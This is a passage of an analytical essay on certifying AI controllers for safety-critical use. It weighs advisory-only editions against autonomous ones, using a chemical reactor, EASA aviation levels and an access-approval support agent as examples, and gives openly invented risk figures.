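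### Does the strictest design keep useful advice off the market?

Certifying for the most autonomous setting is attractive because reviewers have one main argument to assess, and a customer can't invalidate it by changing the setting. The work also falls to the supplier, who knows the product best. At the reactor, the extra cost is smaller than it seems, because a plant that hasn't measured how well its approvers perform needs the stronger SIF anyway.

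The main objection is that some products are useful as advisers but could never qualify to act alone, such as ExxonMobil's system for oilfield reports, whose findings nobody can verify. A supplier that had to certify such a system for autonomous use might never sell it. Evidence from aviation suggests that advisory systems do come first. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, and then to traffic detection. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a practitioner who recommends that flight schools concentrate on Level 1 systems while they wait for rules on higher levels.

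Delaying the advisory product can lose safety benefits as well as money. Suppose operators working without the controller cause 0.3 demands a year on the old SIF, and good advice would reduce this to 0.2. With a PFD of 0.005, the advice has a small benefit, preventing 0.0005 hazardous events a year at each plant, or one in 2,000 years. A plant that switches to "act alone" without improving its SIF has an extra 0.009 events a year, which cancels the benefit of the advice at 18 plants. These figures are invented, but they suggest that selling the advisory product early improves safety only if very few customers can make that switch.

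The objection is therefore a strong argument against requiring every advisory product to qualify for autonomy, but a weak defence of the menu. A supplier can sell an edition that only advises and has no connection for writing setpoints. The rule in EASA's concept paper would allow this, because it depends on what the system is capable of, and an edition that can't act would be at Level 1B. The supplier has to maintain two editions, and a customer who later wants "act alone" has to install the other one and have it assessed. This inconvenience is useful because it makes people notice the change.

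An advisory edition still needs its own safety case. EASA suggests that AI tools in approved aviation organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An operator who reads the same sensors as the controller and accepts nearly everything it proposes doesn't meet that standard. The supplier could claim a lighter assessment for "advise" at a plant where a separate heat-balance calculation checks every recommendation. At other plants, the supplier should assume that operators will follow some of the bad advice.

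The choice of design depends mostly on whether something outside the network can limit the harm. For the reactor, the reagent limit and the SIF can do this, so certifying for "act alone" with a list of site requirements is realistic. A conditional certificate can check the requirements that change from day to day. Atlassian's support agent has no comparable limit when it decides whether an employee should have access to an application. Its supplier would do better to certify the supervised mode, exclude the autonomous mode for sensitive applications, and require a new assessment from any customer who wants to use it for them.
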